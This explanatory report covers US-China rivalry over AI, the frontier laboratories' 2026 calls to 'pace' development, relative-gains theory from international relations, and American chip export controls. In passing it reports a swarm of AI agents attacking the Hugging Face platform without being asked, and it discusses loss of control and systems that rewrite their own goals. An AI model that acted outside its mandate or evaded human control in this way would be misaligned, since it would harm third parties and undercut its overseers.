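# National power and AI laboratories' fear of uncontrolled AI: how the two concerns collide

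## What governments and AI laboratories each fear

Governments that compete over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), above all those of the United States and China, fear falling behind each other. Several of the companies that build the strongest AI systems fear that these systems are improving faster than anyone can learn to control them, and in 2026 some of their chief executives began to ask for a slower pace. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) presents these fears as a dilemma in which moving too fast raises the danger and moving too slowly helps China. The dilemma is real, but it does not follow from the fears themselves, since one concerns a country's position relative to its rivals and the other concerns how fast AI improves relative to people's ability to control it. Whether a slowdown eases one fear while worsening the other depends on who slows down and on how much each side can see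 of what the other is doing.

### Actors and terms

In the United States, the White House sets the direction of AI policy, the Commerce Department decides which advanced chips companies may sell abroad, and Congress has so far passed no comprehensive AI law. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and want to change that, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that many bills are circulating and there is no consensus on what a law should contain. The Chinese government also says it is concerned about control. Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in November that the two countries should make sure AI stays under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Kumari notes that other countries, including American allies, risk having little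 say over the rules if the two powers treat AI mainly as a contest.

Since September 2026, American officials have called AI in general "super intelligence" (SI), and the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Elsewhere, superintelligence means AI that surpasses human intelligence, so an official's remark about SI may concern ordinary AI systems.

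Frontier laboratories are companies that build frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. (A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT.) The main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Their Chinese competitors include the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and a handful of startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Anthropic and OpenAI support a coordinated slowdown, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has pushed back against one, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports. Yet Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that he could hardly imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military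 SI*.

All of these companies need compute, the processing power that specialised chips in data centres supply for training and running models. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. The think tank IFP estimates that American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* The need for compute gives chip makers a stake in the matter, above all Nvidia, the largest of them. Export controls, the limits that a government puts on selling or giving foreigners access to chips, chip-making tools or models, restrict Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers. Nvidia therefore has a commercial reason to dislike both a slowdown and an export ban. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismisses the risks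 of AI as overblown. He also lobbied for months for permission to sell the company's H200 chips in China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The worried laboratories most fear loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. A mild early example occurred in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to, causing little damage. The laboratories also fear the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. It is "full" when no human takes part. The companies say a partial form has begun. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its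 models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Its researchers attributed much of the difference to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The proposed remedy is pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, popularized the term that autumn. ChinaTalk points out that delaying a finished model's public release for a few more months of tests is not pacing, because capabilities inside the laboratory keep growing in the meantime.

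### The gap and the level of danger

Scholars of international relations distinguish absolute gain, what a state gains, from relative gain, what it gains compared with a rival. If two countries both double their computing power, each has gained in absolute terms, but neither has gained relative to the other. A government that cares about relative gain may reject a deal that would benefit both countries, because the other would benefit more.

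If a single number could express the capability of each country's best model, A for the leading country and B for its rival, the government would be concerned with the gap, A − B. The laboratory would be concerned with how far capability exceeds S, the highest level that existing safety methods can keep under human control. That excess is A − S in the leading country and B − S in its rival. It makes sense to add the two, because an AI system that escapes control in one country can do damage in the other.

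Suppose country A is at 100 points, country B at 90 and safety research (S) at 80. Over the coming year, each country adds 20 points, or 10 if it slows down, and safety research adds 10.

| | A | B | S | Gap (A − B) | Danger (A − S plus B − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 90 | 80 | 10 | 20 + 10 = 30 |
| In a year, nobody slows | 120 | 110 | 90 | 10 | 30 + 20 = 50 |
| In a year, both slow | 110 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 20 + 10 = 30 |
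| In a year, only the first slows | 110 | 110 | 90 | 0 | 20 + 20 = 40 |

When both countries slow down, the gap between them stays at 10 and the danger stops growing. When the first country slows alone, it gains half as much safety and loses its whole lead. If only the most capable model is counted, the two outcomes are the same after one year, with an excess of 20 in both. They differ after a second year at the same speeds. If the first country has slowed alone, it is at 120, the second country is at 130, and safety methods are at 100, so the excess is 30 instead of the 20 it would be if both had slowed.

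The two concerns are therefore logically compatible. A government that wants to keep its lead loses nothing in the third row, and may even gain, since analysts mostly measure a lead in months. A 10-point gap equals six months at a pace of 20 points a year, but twelve months at 10 points a year.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, recounts asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for the United States. Nobody had a clear answer, and judging by American policy, the implicit one was "the larger, the better". A government that thinks this way and expects to extend its lead has a reason to refuse even an equal slowdown.

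The last row of the table assumes, perhaps too pessimistically, that the second country's progress does not depend on the first's. ChinaTalk argues that much of it does. Chinese models trail by six or seven months, when on compute alone they should trail by about thirteen. IFP attributes roughly half of that difference to distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. If American laboratories slow down, Chinese ones have less to copy. If the second country therefore adds 15 points instead of 20, it ends the year at 105, the gap shrinks to 5 instead of zero, and the danger comes to 35. That fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that limits on what American laboratories may use would remove a sizable part of the lead but probably not all of it. The article acknowledges that evidence on distillation is scarce, and other estimates vary widely, so the direction of the correction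 is more reliable than its size.

The gap between American and Chinese models is easier to measure than S, because analysts can run both countries' models through the same tests. No comparable measurement exists for S. METR's estimate covers how fast capabilities improve, but not how fast safety methods do. An official considering a slowdown can therefore put a number on what the country would lose, but has mostly arguments about what it would gain.

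Some people in both governments and laboratories share both worries. Amodei wants AI development to be paced and the United States to stay ahead. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said both that laboratories should answer for what they create and that America must stay ahead of China, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times.

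### Four routes to a collision

An equal slowdown might satisfy both worries, but there are four obstacles to it. Whoever slows down alone loses the lead, checking an agreement exposes secrets, the state wants command of the laboratory, and each side suspects that the other's safety rules are meant to put it at a disadvantage.

Slowing down alone means losing ground to rivals, as the last row of the table shows. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (quoted by 80,000 Hours). According to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American laboratory delayed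 by six weeks and Chinese ones lost no time, that would use up between a tenth and a quarter of the lead. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the same delay by one company alone would use up a larger share of any lead it has over its domestic rivals.

An agreement would remove that disadvantage if each party could verify that the other was keeping it. But an inspector would have to learn how much compute a laboratory is using, what it is using it for, and how good the resulting models are, which is much of what a spy would want to know. The most valuable secret is a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. Anthropic said that it was using its six weeks partly to guard its weights better. The problem is manageable within one country. According to ABC News, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to take in embedded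 evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, who would have offices, badges and company laptops. It is harder to imagine OpenAI giving a Chinese official such access, or DeepSeek giving it to an American one.

If frontier models determine how powerful a country is, its government will be reluctant to let a private company decide how fast they are developed or how they are used. In June 2026 the White House banned two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. It had no AI safety law to invoke, so it used export-control law, Garekar reports. The stated motive was security, and laboratories that ask for regulation can hardly object to state authority as such. They would have stronger grounds to object if a government used the same authority to make them develop models faster.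 So far, though, Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to AP. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, fears not only loss of control but also too much power in the hands of one person or company, Kumari reports. That second danger is a reason for public oversight of laboratories, but also a reason not to let a president command them all.

Even a sincere proposal can arouse suspicion. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that within days of Amodei's essay, Trump cast the push for a slowdown as a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media described it as an American strategy of containment. The Chinese reading has some basis, since Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while holding firm on export controls. In the example, controls that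 slow only the second country leave A at 120 and B at 100. The danger is then 40, the same as when only the first country slows, but the gap doubles to 20. The same measure is both a safety policy and a way to hold back a rival, and the rival cannot tell from the measure alone which purpose came first. Americans suspect one another in much the same way. Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", in which established companies use rules to hobble newer competitors.

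Amodei published his call in September 2026, and Trump refused to slow down. Yet before the month ended, Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with the heads of six American companies and agreed with Beijing on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. On 3 December the companies agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of their models by the end of the year, a first deadline under the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

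## Why a government cares about its lead over a rival

The reasoning that makes a president care about a lead of a few months over a rival is older than AI. It comes from a debate among international relations scholars over whether a state can sensibly refuse a bargain that benefits it because a rival would benefit more, a concern known as relative gains.

### Refusing a deal that benefits both sides

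Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued against scholars who held that institutions could help states cooperate even though no authority stands above them to enforce their promises. He accepted that starting point, which the field calls anarchy, but drew a more pessimistic conclusion from it. Because a state has nobody to call on for help, it has to consider that today's partner may turn its gains into weapons or leverage tomorrow.

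The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put a similar idea into a formula for an AI race. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) They define a state's security, U, as

U = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

where ψ, the Greek letter psi, is a "rivalry coefficient". At ψ = 0 the state cares only about its own capability, and at ψ = 1 only about the gap. Above 1, it would give up a point of its own to take one away from the rival.

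Suppose a deal would lift country A from 10 to 12 and country B from 8 to 11. Both gain, but B gains more.

| ψ | A's security without the deal (10 − 8ψ) | With the deal (12 − 11ψ) | A's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | accepts |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 | accepts |
| 2/3 | 4.67 | 4.67 | indifferent |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | refuses |

The deal changes A's security by 2 − 3ψ, so A accepts only if ψ is below two thirds. In general, A accepts when ψ is smaller than its own gain divided by its rival's. B's security changes by 3 − 2ψ, so B accepts at any ψ below 1.5. If the two countries are equally rivalrous, with ψ = 1 for instance, B wants the deal and A blocks it. They might save the deal by reducing B's gain from 3 to 2, which would satisfy A at any ψ below 1. The theory therefore predicts that countries will bargain a lot over shares and refuse a deal only when bargaining fails.

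In Grieco's own formula, a state takes its own gain and subtracts k times the amount by which its partner's gain exceeds it. His k corresponds to ψ = k / (1 + k), which stays below 1 however large k becomes, so a state that follows the formula will always accept an equal gain. Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism* (1992) uses a numerical example to show that the formula is milder than Grieco's prose. If a state expects 25 units and its partner 60, under Grieco's verbal rule it should refuse, because the partner gains more. With k at 0.7, however, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is just enough for the state to accept.

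Lieshout's other objection, which matters more for AI, is that a state should compare a deal with what will happen without one, and Grieco left that comparison out. A country facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. Two governments would be in a similar position if they believed that an unrestrained race would end with neither of them in control of its AI systems. The formula with ψ has no term for this danger. Catalini and colleagues justify the omission by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while misaligned AI is a future one. They conclude that competing states will cut safety effort to the minimum they can. That conclusion is hard to avoid if safety work slows capability and only capability counts, but models of racing that include a shared danger can give different results.

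The formula also applies to a slowdown. In the earlier example of countries at 100 and 90 points, both lose 10 points over a year if they slow down equally. A's security changes by −10 + 10ψ, which is zero at ψ = 1 and positive above it, so an intensely rivalrous government has no reason to refuse the deal. But if A slows down and B secretly does not, A's security is 10ψ lower than if B had kept the deal. Rivalry therefore makes A more afraid of being cheated, but not more afraid of an equal slowdown.

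### Where the theory stops working

Two political scientists soon narrowed Grieco's claim. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that concern for relative gains hinders cooperation between two states. But he showed that it matters much less if their situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. (In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.) It also matters less when there are more than two competitors. The intuition is that if a state refuses a deal with one rival, that rival may sign with another state instead, and the state that refused may fall behind both.

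This offers little reassurance here, because Snidal allowed that relative gains could still shape cooperation where a small number of states are central, and two states are at the frontier of AI. Grieco also objected, in an exchange with his critics Powell and Snidal, that Snidal's assumptions had let him avoid answering the realist argument (*The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993).

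Robert Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern with relative gains to the constraints they face, whereas earlier writers had simply assumed that states prefer either relative or absolute gains. In practice, according to an essay published by E-International Relations, cooperation is unlikely when states would lose little by fighting and becomes feasible when they would lose enough to deter conflict. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) argues that how much a state cares about relative gains is something to explain, and so cannot serve as the explanation. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it ignored other reasons states care about relative gains.

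If Powell is right, ψ should rise with how easily a rival can use its gain as a weapon, so it is not a fixed trait of the American or the Chinese government. Two nuclear powers that could destroy each other ought to have a fairly low ψ, since war between them would be ruinous, but strategists worry that AI might change this.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (Robert Jervis, 1978) is the standard account of how such worries reinforce themselves. When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours cannot be sure that it only wants protection, so they arm too. All of them may end up less safe even though none planned an attack. Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

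Civilian and military uses of AI are hard to tell apart. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI could become both the source of a country's economic competitiveness, by automating labour, and a means of dominating rivals militarily. A data centre that trains a model to write software looks much like one that trains a model to break into other people's computers. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay critical of American policy, argues that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the army. American officials nevertheless justified restrictions on chips partly by possible military use. Even if the essay is right about the companies today, American officials cannot know what they will do for the army in five years.

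Secrecy makes this worse. The Cairo Review predicted that American laboratories would keep their strongest systems unpublished while working closely with their government, which would make it harder for other governments to judge how close anyone was to AGI. A government that cannot see its rival's progress has to guess, and an official who underestimates that progress will get more blame than one who overestimates it.

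The third aggravating factor is that a temporary lead could become permanent. In most arms races, the side that is behind can catch up later. Some strategists think that AI could confer a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to prevent anyone else from ever catching up, for example because the leader's AI systems improve themselves faster than a rival can copy them. Anyone who believes this will treat even a small lead as urgent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the prospect of such an advantage could set off an intense security dilemma and an arms race that at most one side could win, with no guarantee that the winner would be the United States.

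A state that expects to lose the AI race may start a conflict before the race is decided. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, players often failed despite pursuing strong safety policies, because states that were behind started a conflict to stop a rival from making its dominance permanent. This finding rests on the impressions of the people who ran the games, and players risk nothing when they start a war. Still, the Cairo Review describes a similar danger over Taiwan. If Beijing believed, rightly or wrongly, that American companies were close to AGI with chips made there, it might act against the island in a way it would not otherwise have considered.

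### The reasons that Americans and Chinese give

When Trump refused to slow down in September 2026, his reason was almost purely about relative gains. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, adding that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. Bessent shares that aim. Garekar reports that Trump also regards light regulation as good for the American economy, an argument about absolute gains that would hold even if China did not exist. The idea of a race had official backing before Trump's second term. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

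Two of the American arguments are hard to reconcile. One is that AI will decide which country wins. The other is Trump's claim that the laboratories' warnings are a hoax and that robots are not going to take over the world. AI that decides which country wins would have to be extremely powerful, and the laboratories are afraid of losing control of extremely powerful AI. One can hold both positions by assuming that such systems will be decisive and also easy to control, but that assumption needs more support than an appeal to China.

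Sacks, by contrast, wrote that he supports a company's decision to slow down if its unreleased models frighten it, but he told such companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that the companies' motives are not purely altruistic, since they face enormous liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. His support for voluntary slowdowns is hard to reconcile with his view that every month of the lead counts, because a voluntary slowdown loses as many months as one required by law. He seems to object more to rules and coordination than to lost time.

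China says publicly that it is not racing. In July 2026 Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategies, told the state-run Global Times that the country "isn't seeking competition with any nation", and cited Xi's call for AI that is open, inclusive, secure and controllable (Lin and Chen, 2026, *From digital to embodied intelligence*). Chinese companies' behaviour looks more competitive. According to a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, cited by NDTV, ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026, against at least 10 to 12 launches or updates by the main American laboratories. The count mixes major models with minor variants, so it is evidence of effort on both sides but gives little indication of who is ahead.

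Chinese scientists gave fuller reasons at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong in December, according to The Free Press Journal, which drew on South China Morning Post reporting. Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. He said "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. He would restrict only systems that could go beyond the limits of their design or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than powerful figures with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting.

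Gao's proposal depends on knowing which systems are dangerous before they do damage. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, pointed out that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. Gong's comparison has a similar weakness, because engineers know fairly well why aircraft fail. Neither Gao nor Gong opposed working with the United States. The panellists saw room for cooperation through the two countries' new dialogue and their mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. Gong wanted the countries to start by agreeing on what counts as an accident.

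None of these Chinese speakers mentioned protecting a lead, and China has none in frontier models. An equal slowdown freezes the ranking, which is a drawback for the country that is behind but not for the leader. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* offers a parallel in the 1993 agreement between China and India, which confirmed the existing line along their disputed border. India gave up no territory that it held, but the agreement was a loss relative to what it wanted. China would be in India's position in a freeze on AI. One would expect a country that hopes to catch up to say that "development is paramount."

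### How large the American lead is

Estimates made in 2025 and 2026 agree that the United States is ahead. They disagree about the distance, mostly because they measure different things.

In his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the American blogger Scott Alexander divides the race into compute, models and applications. He estimates that America has about ten times as much compute as China, which he considers equal to a lead of one or two years. Later estimates of the lead in models are shorter.

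| What the estimate compares | American lead | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 6 to 7 months | ChinaTalk |
| Models | 6 to 9 months | Sacks |
| Models | rarely more than 6 to 12 months | passage on Anthropic's delay |
| Total compute | about 10 times, or 1 to 2 years | Astral Codex Ten |
| Total compute | about 16 times | IFP |
| Compute added during 2026 | 31 times without smuggling, 10 times with it | IFP, cited by Astral Codex Ten |

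Estimates of the lead in models are fairly consistent, even though Sacks and Anthropic disagree about what to do with them. The lead in compute is longer than the lead in models, partly because distillation helps Chinese laboratories make up for having fewer chips. Smuggling explains some of the spread in the compute estimates. IFP's projection for 2026 changed by a factor of three depending on whether illegal shipments continued at their usual rate.

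Converting a compute ratio into a lead in months adds further uncertainty. A tenfold advantage is a twelve-month lead if the compute behind the leading models grows tenfold every year, and a twenty-four-month lead if that growth takes two years. Two analysts who agree on which chips each country has could therefore report leads that differ by a year.

A subtler problem is that outsiders can compare only released models. If American laboratories hold back their best systems for longer than Chinese ones do, these comparisons understate the American lead, and they overstate it if the reverse is true. The best available estimate of the lead in models is probably six months to a year, but a government that fears the worst can always suppose that its rival is hiding a better model.

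### Does coming first decide the contest?

All these estimates matter less if being first is less of an advantage. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that historians and officials pay too much attention to who invents a technology. Steam power, electricity and computing were general-purpose technologies, useful in almost every industry, and in his account the countries that rose were those that spread them widely through their economies. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the strongest economy because it had more engineers and workshops able to use new machine tools. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, because American firms were better at using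 computers across the economy. Spreading these technologies took decades, so a lead of a few months at the start would have made little difference.

If AI follows this pattern, slowing the development of the most advanced models would do little to weaken a country. Companies, hospitals and armies could go on adopting existing models, and most of the power would come from that adoption. A pause in development might even give them time to make fuller use of the models they have.

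China appears to be betting on something like this. Alexander describes its strategy as a "fast follow": accept models a year or two behind the American ones, spend about ten years catching up in chips, and meanwhile put AI into factories, drones and public services faster than the United States does. Andrea Renda, a European researcher quoted in Global Times' *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area* (2026), praised the same focus on industry and public services. Joseph Ngai, McKinsey's chairman for Greater China, claims in Zhou's *AI narrows global knowledge gap to fuel HK startups* (2026) that robotics, AI in physical machines and deep supply chains put Chinese industry five to ten years ahead of its peers. That figure covers much besides AI, and Ngai is a consultant who sells advice to companies worried about China. Ding is more sceptical, having found in earlier work that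 China was better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy. On his theory, the United States may have less to fear from China than either Trump or Ngai supposes.

The reply to Ding is that AI may not resemble electricity, because a generator could not design a better generator. If AI systems can do most of the work of building their successors, the leader might pull away in months, before the technology has had decades to spread. Alexander uses this argument against China's strategy, saying that an advantage in drones and humanoid robots would be much less impressive against a rival with superintelligent models. He also thought that China accepted being behind because its leaders did not really believe in recursive self-improvement. This may be out of date, since much of the discussion in Hong Kong a year later was about recursive self-improvement, and the panellists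 reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with it.

The disagreement is about how fast self-improvement would go and whether anything outside the laboratory would slow it. Ding's historical cases cannot settle this, because none of the earlier technologies improved itself, and the opposing view has no historical cases at all. Even if a decisive lead is possible, a government might not benefit from it, since a rival that saw it coming would have good reason to interfere, as the losing players in Intelligence Rising did. The belief that first place decides everything is also a poor argument for ignoring loss of control, because it assumes fast self-improvement, which would leave people the least time to correct a mistake.

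### What safety rules would cost

Even if a lead of a few months matters, Alexander argues, safety rules would cause too little delay to affect the race. The laws he considered, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require large developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models can help cause mass casualties, and report serious findings to the government. He guessed that the tests would cost a company $25 million, a thousandth or less of the $25 billion to $75 billion needed to train a next-generation model. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the figure to about 1 percent. A later round of rules, with outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1 percent. An American model that could have been 10 times as large as China's best would then be about 9.8 times as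 large.

He estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, so that is a loss of three to six days. Even if he is wrong by a factor of five and the rules add 10 percent to the cost, the loss would be two weeks to a month. By comparison, he cites an IFP estimate that a proposal to sell advanced chips to China would have cut the American compute advantage from 10–30 times to about 2 times. He finds it odd that some of the people most alarmed by safety rules supported those sales.

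By the autumn of 2026, laboratories were asking for much more than the paperwork and tests whose cost Alexander had estimated. Pacing means giving up development time. Anthropic's six-week delay, converted at the same rate, is equivalent to raising the cost of a training run by 14 to 30 percent, and a slowdown meant to let safety research catch up could last far longer. His estimate is therefore evidence against officials' claim that any safety law would hand victory to China, but it does not address an official's refusal to slow down alone. Alexander acknowledged that rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially might come one day.

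He also doubted that safety rules would shrink the lead at all. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they protect unreleased model weights, and the precautions that stop an AI system from getting out of a data centre also make it harder for a Chinese spy to get in. Chips that report their location would help enforce an international pause, and would expose smugglers in the meantime. If one stolen model is worth several months to China, a rule that prevents the theft could save many times the delay it causes. That delay is a matter of days, but the benefit is much less certain because nobody has measured how many thefts such rules would prevent.

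## How control of chips, data centres and standards becomes national power

The American lead in AI depends largely on compute, which comes from a supply chain where a few companies carry out the hardest steps. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how a state can turn such an arrangement into power. Global networks of trade, finance and data tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining where everyone else already is. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut off a rival (the "chokepoint effect") and collect information from whatever passes through (the "panopticon effect"). Farrell and Newman's best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service through which banks arrange international payments. The United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money after 2001, and in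 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

A state that can deny access can also bargain over it. How much it can demand depends on how many other suppliers there are and how long a rival would need to build its own supply. Using this power tends to weaken it, because every country that sees a state exploit a chokepoint has a reason to look for a way around it.

### The supply chain, step by step

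Control over chips starts with the tools that make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026), a former senior director for technology at the National Security Council, says American coordination with the Netherlands since 2019 has kept China from the frontier of chip manufacturing. He was arguing for stricter controls before a Senate committee, and he acknowledges that the current ones have gaps. China still buys large volumes of chip-making equipment from Japanese and Dutch suppliers, and from American companies that ship from plants abroad. He thinks tools may be the most important thing to control, because they would let China produce its own chips in the future, while finished chips only add to the computing power it has now.

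The US government has no direct authority over a Dutch company. It relies on persuasion and on the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. A December 2024 regulation widened the rule's reach. It also tightened controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of that memory.

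Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Manufacturing is the hardest step in the chip supply chain to replace and the most exposed, because China claims Taiwan as its own territory. Feith warned in June 2026 that a gap in American rules might let Chinese companies order advanced chips from TSMC or Samsung. In November the Commerce Department narrowed that gap by generally requiring factories to treat an advanced processor with a Chinese designer as a restricted data-centre chip unless American officials have approved or authorised the designer.

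At the design stage, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor is Huawei. Feith cites a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that puts Nvidia's best chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's, a gap that could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which went on sale in early 2026, still trails Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The gap in quantity is wider. IFP estimated American production in 2026 at the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, which makes American output 43 to 111 times as large.

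Those ratios far exceed the American advantage of 10 to 16 times in total compute, mainly because China's stock also includes foreign chips. Some were bought legally, either before the controls or in versions that the controls allowed, and others were smuggled. The production figures therefore describe what China could build if it had to rely mostly on Huawei. They are forecasts, and Feith chose them to support his case, but even a large error would leave Huawei far behind.

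A shortage of electricity can hold a country back, but electricity is not a chokepoint, because no rival can switch off the country's power stations. Feith lists enormous energy resources among China's strengths. Ample power also makes up for some of a country's weakness in chips, since a company can wire together a larger number of slow chips if it has the electricity to run them.

Electricity use helps a government monitor data centres, because the largest draw hundreds of megawatts, which is hard to hide. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their power use and their imports of GPUs, the processors that do most AI work.

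The chain ends with the cloud, where customers rent chips instead of buying them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose among the top importers of advanced American chips as the United States tightened its controls on sales to China. Data centres there could serve Chinese customers, who were barred from buying the chips but apparently allowed to rent time on them.

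China has its own chokepoint earlier in the supply chain, in raw materials. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) puts China's share at 91 percent of rare-earth refining and 94 percent of magnet production, but gives no source. China also dominates the supply of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors, satellites and weapons.

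Beijing has already used this position to bargain with Washington. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies, to any firm at least half owned by companies on the list. China threatened retaliation and introduced controls on rare earths. Each government then eased its restrictions to get relief from the other's. By mid-November the United States had suspended the ownership rule for a year (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*), and China had paused its controls.

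### American chip controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. BIS later said it aimed to limit China's ability to buy such chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage". The first rules capped how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, and Nvidia designed products for China that stayed just under the cap. A year later BIS switched to performance density, roughly computing power per unit of chip area, and extended its licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop resale, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

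In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into tiers with different access to chips and controlled exports of model weights. That May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Feith argues that this accidentally opened a loophole, because the rule had absorbed older restrictions on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. For months, it seems, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in Shanghai could buy servers full of them through its Malaysian subsidiary. BIS declared on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence.

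Policy on sales to China itself moved the other way. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

- Sales must not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.
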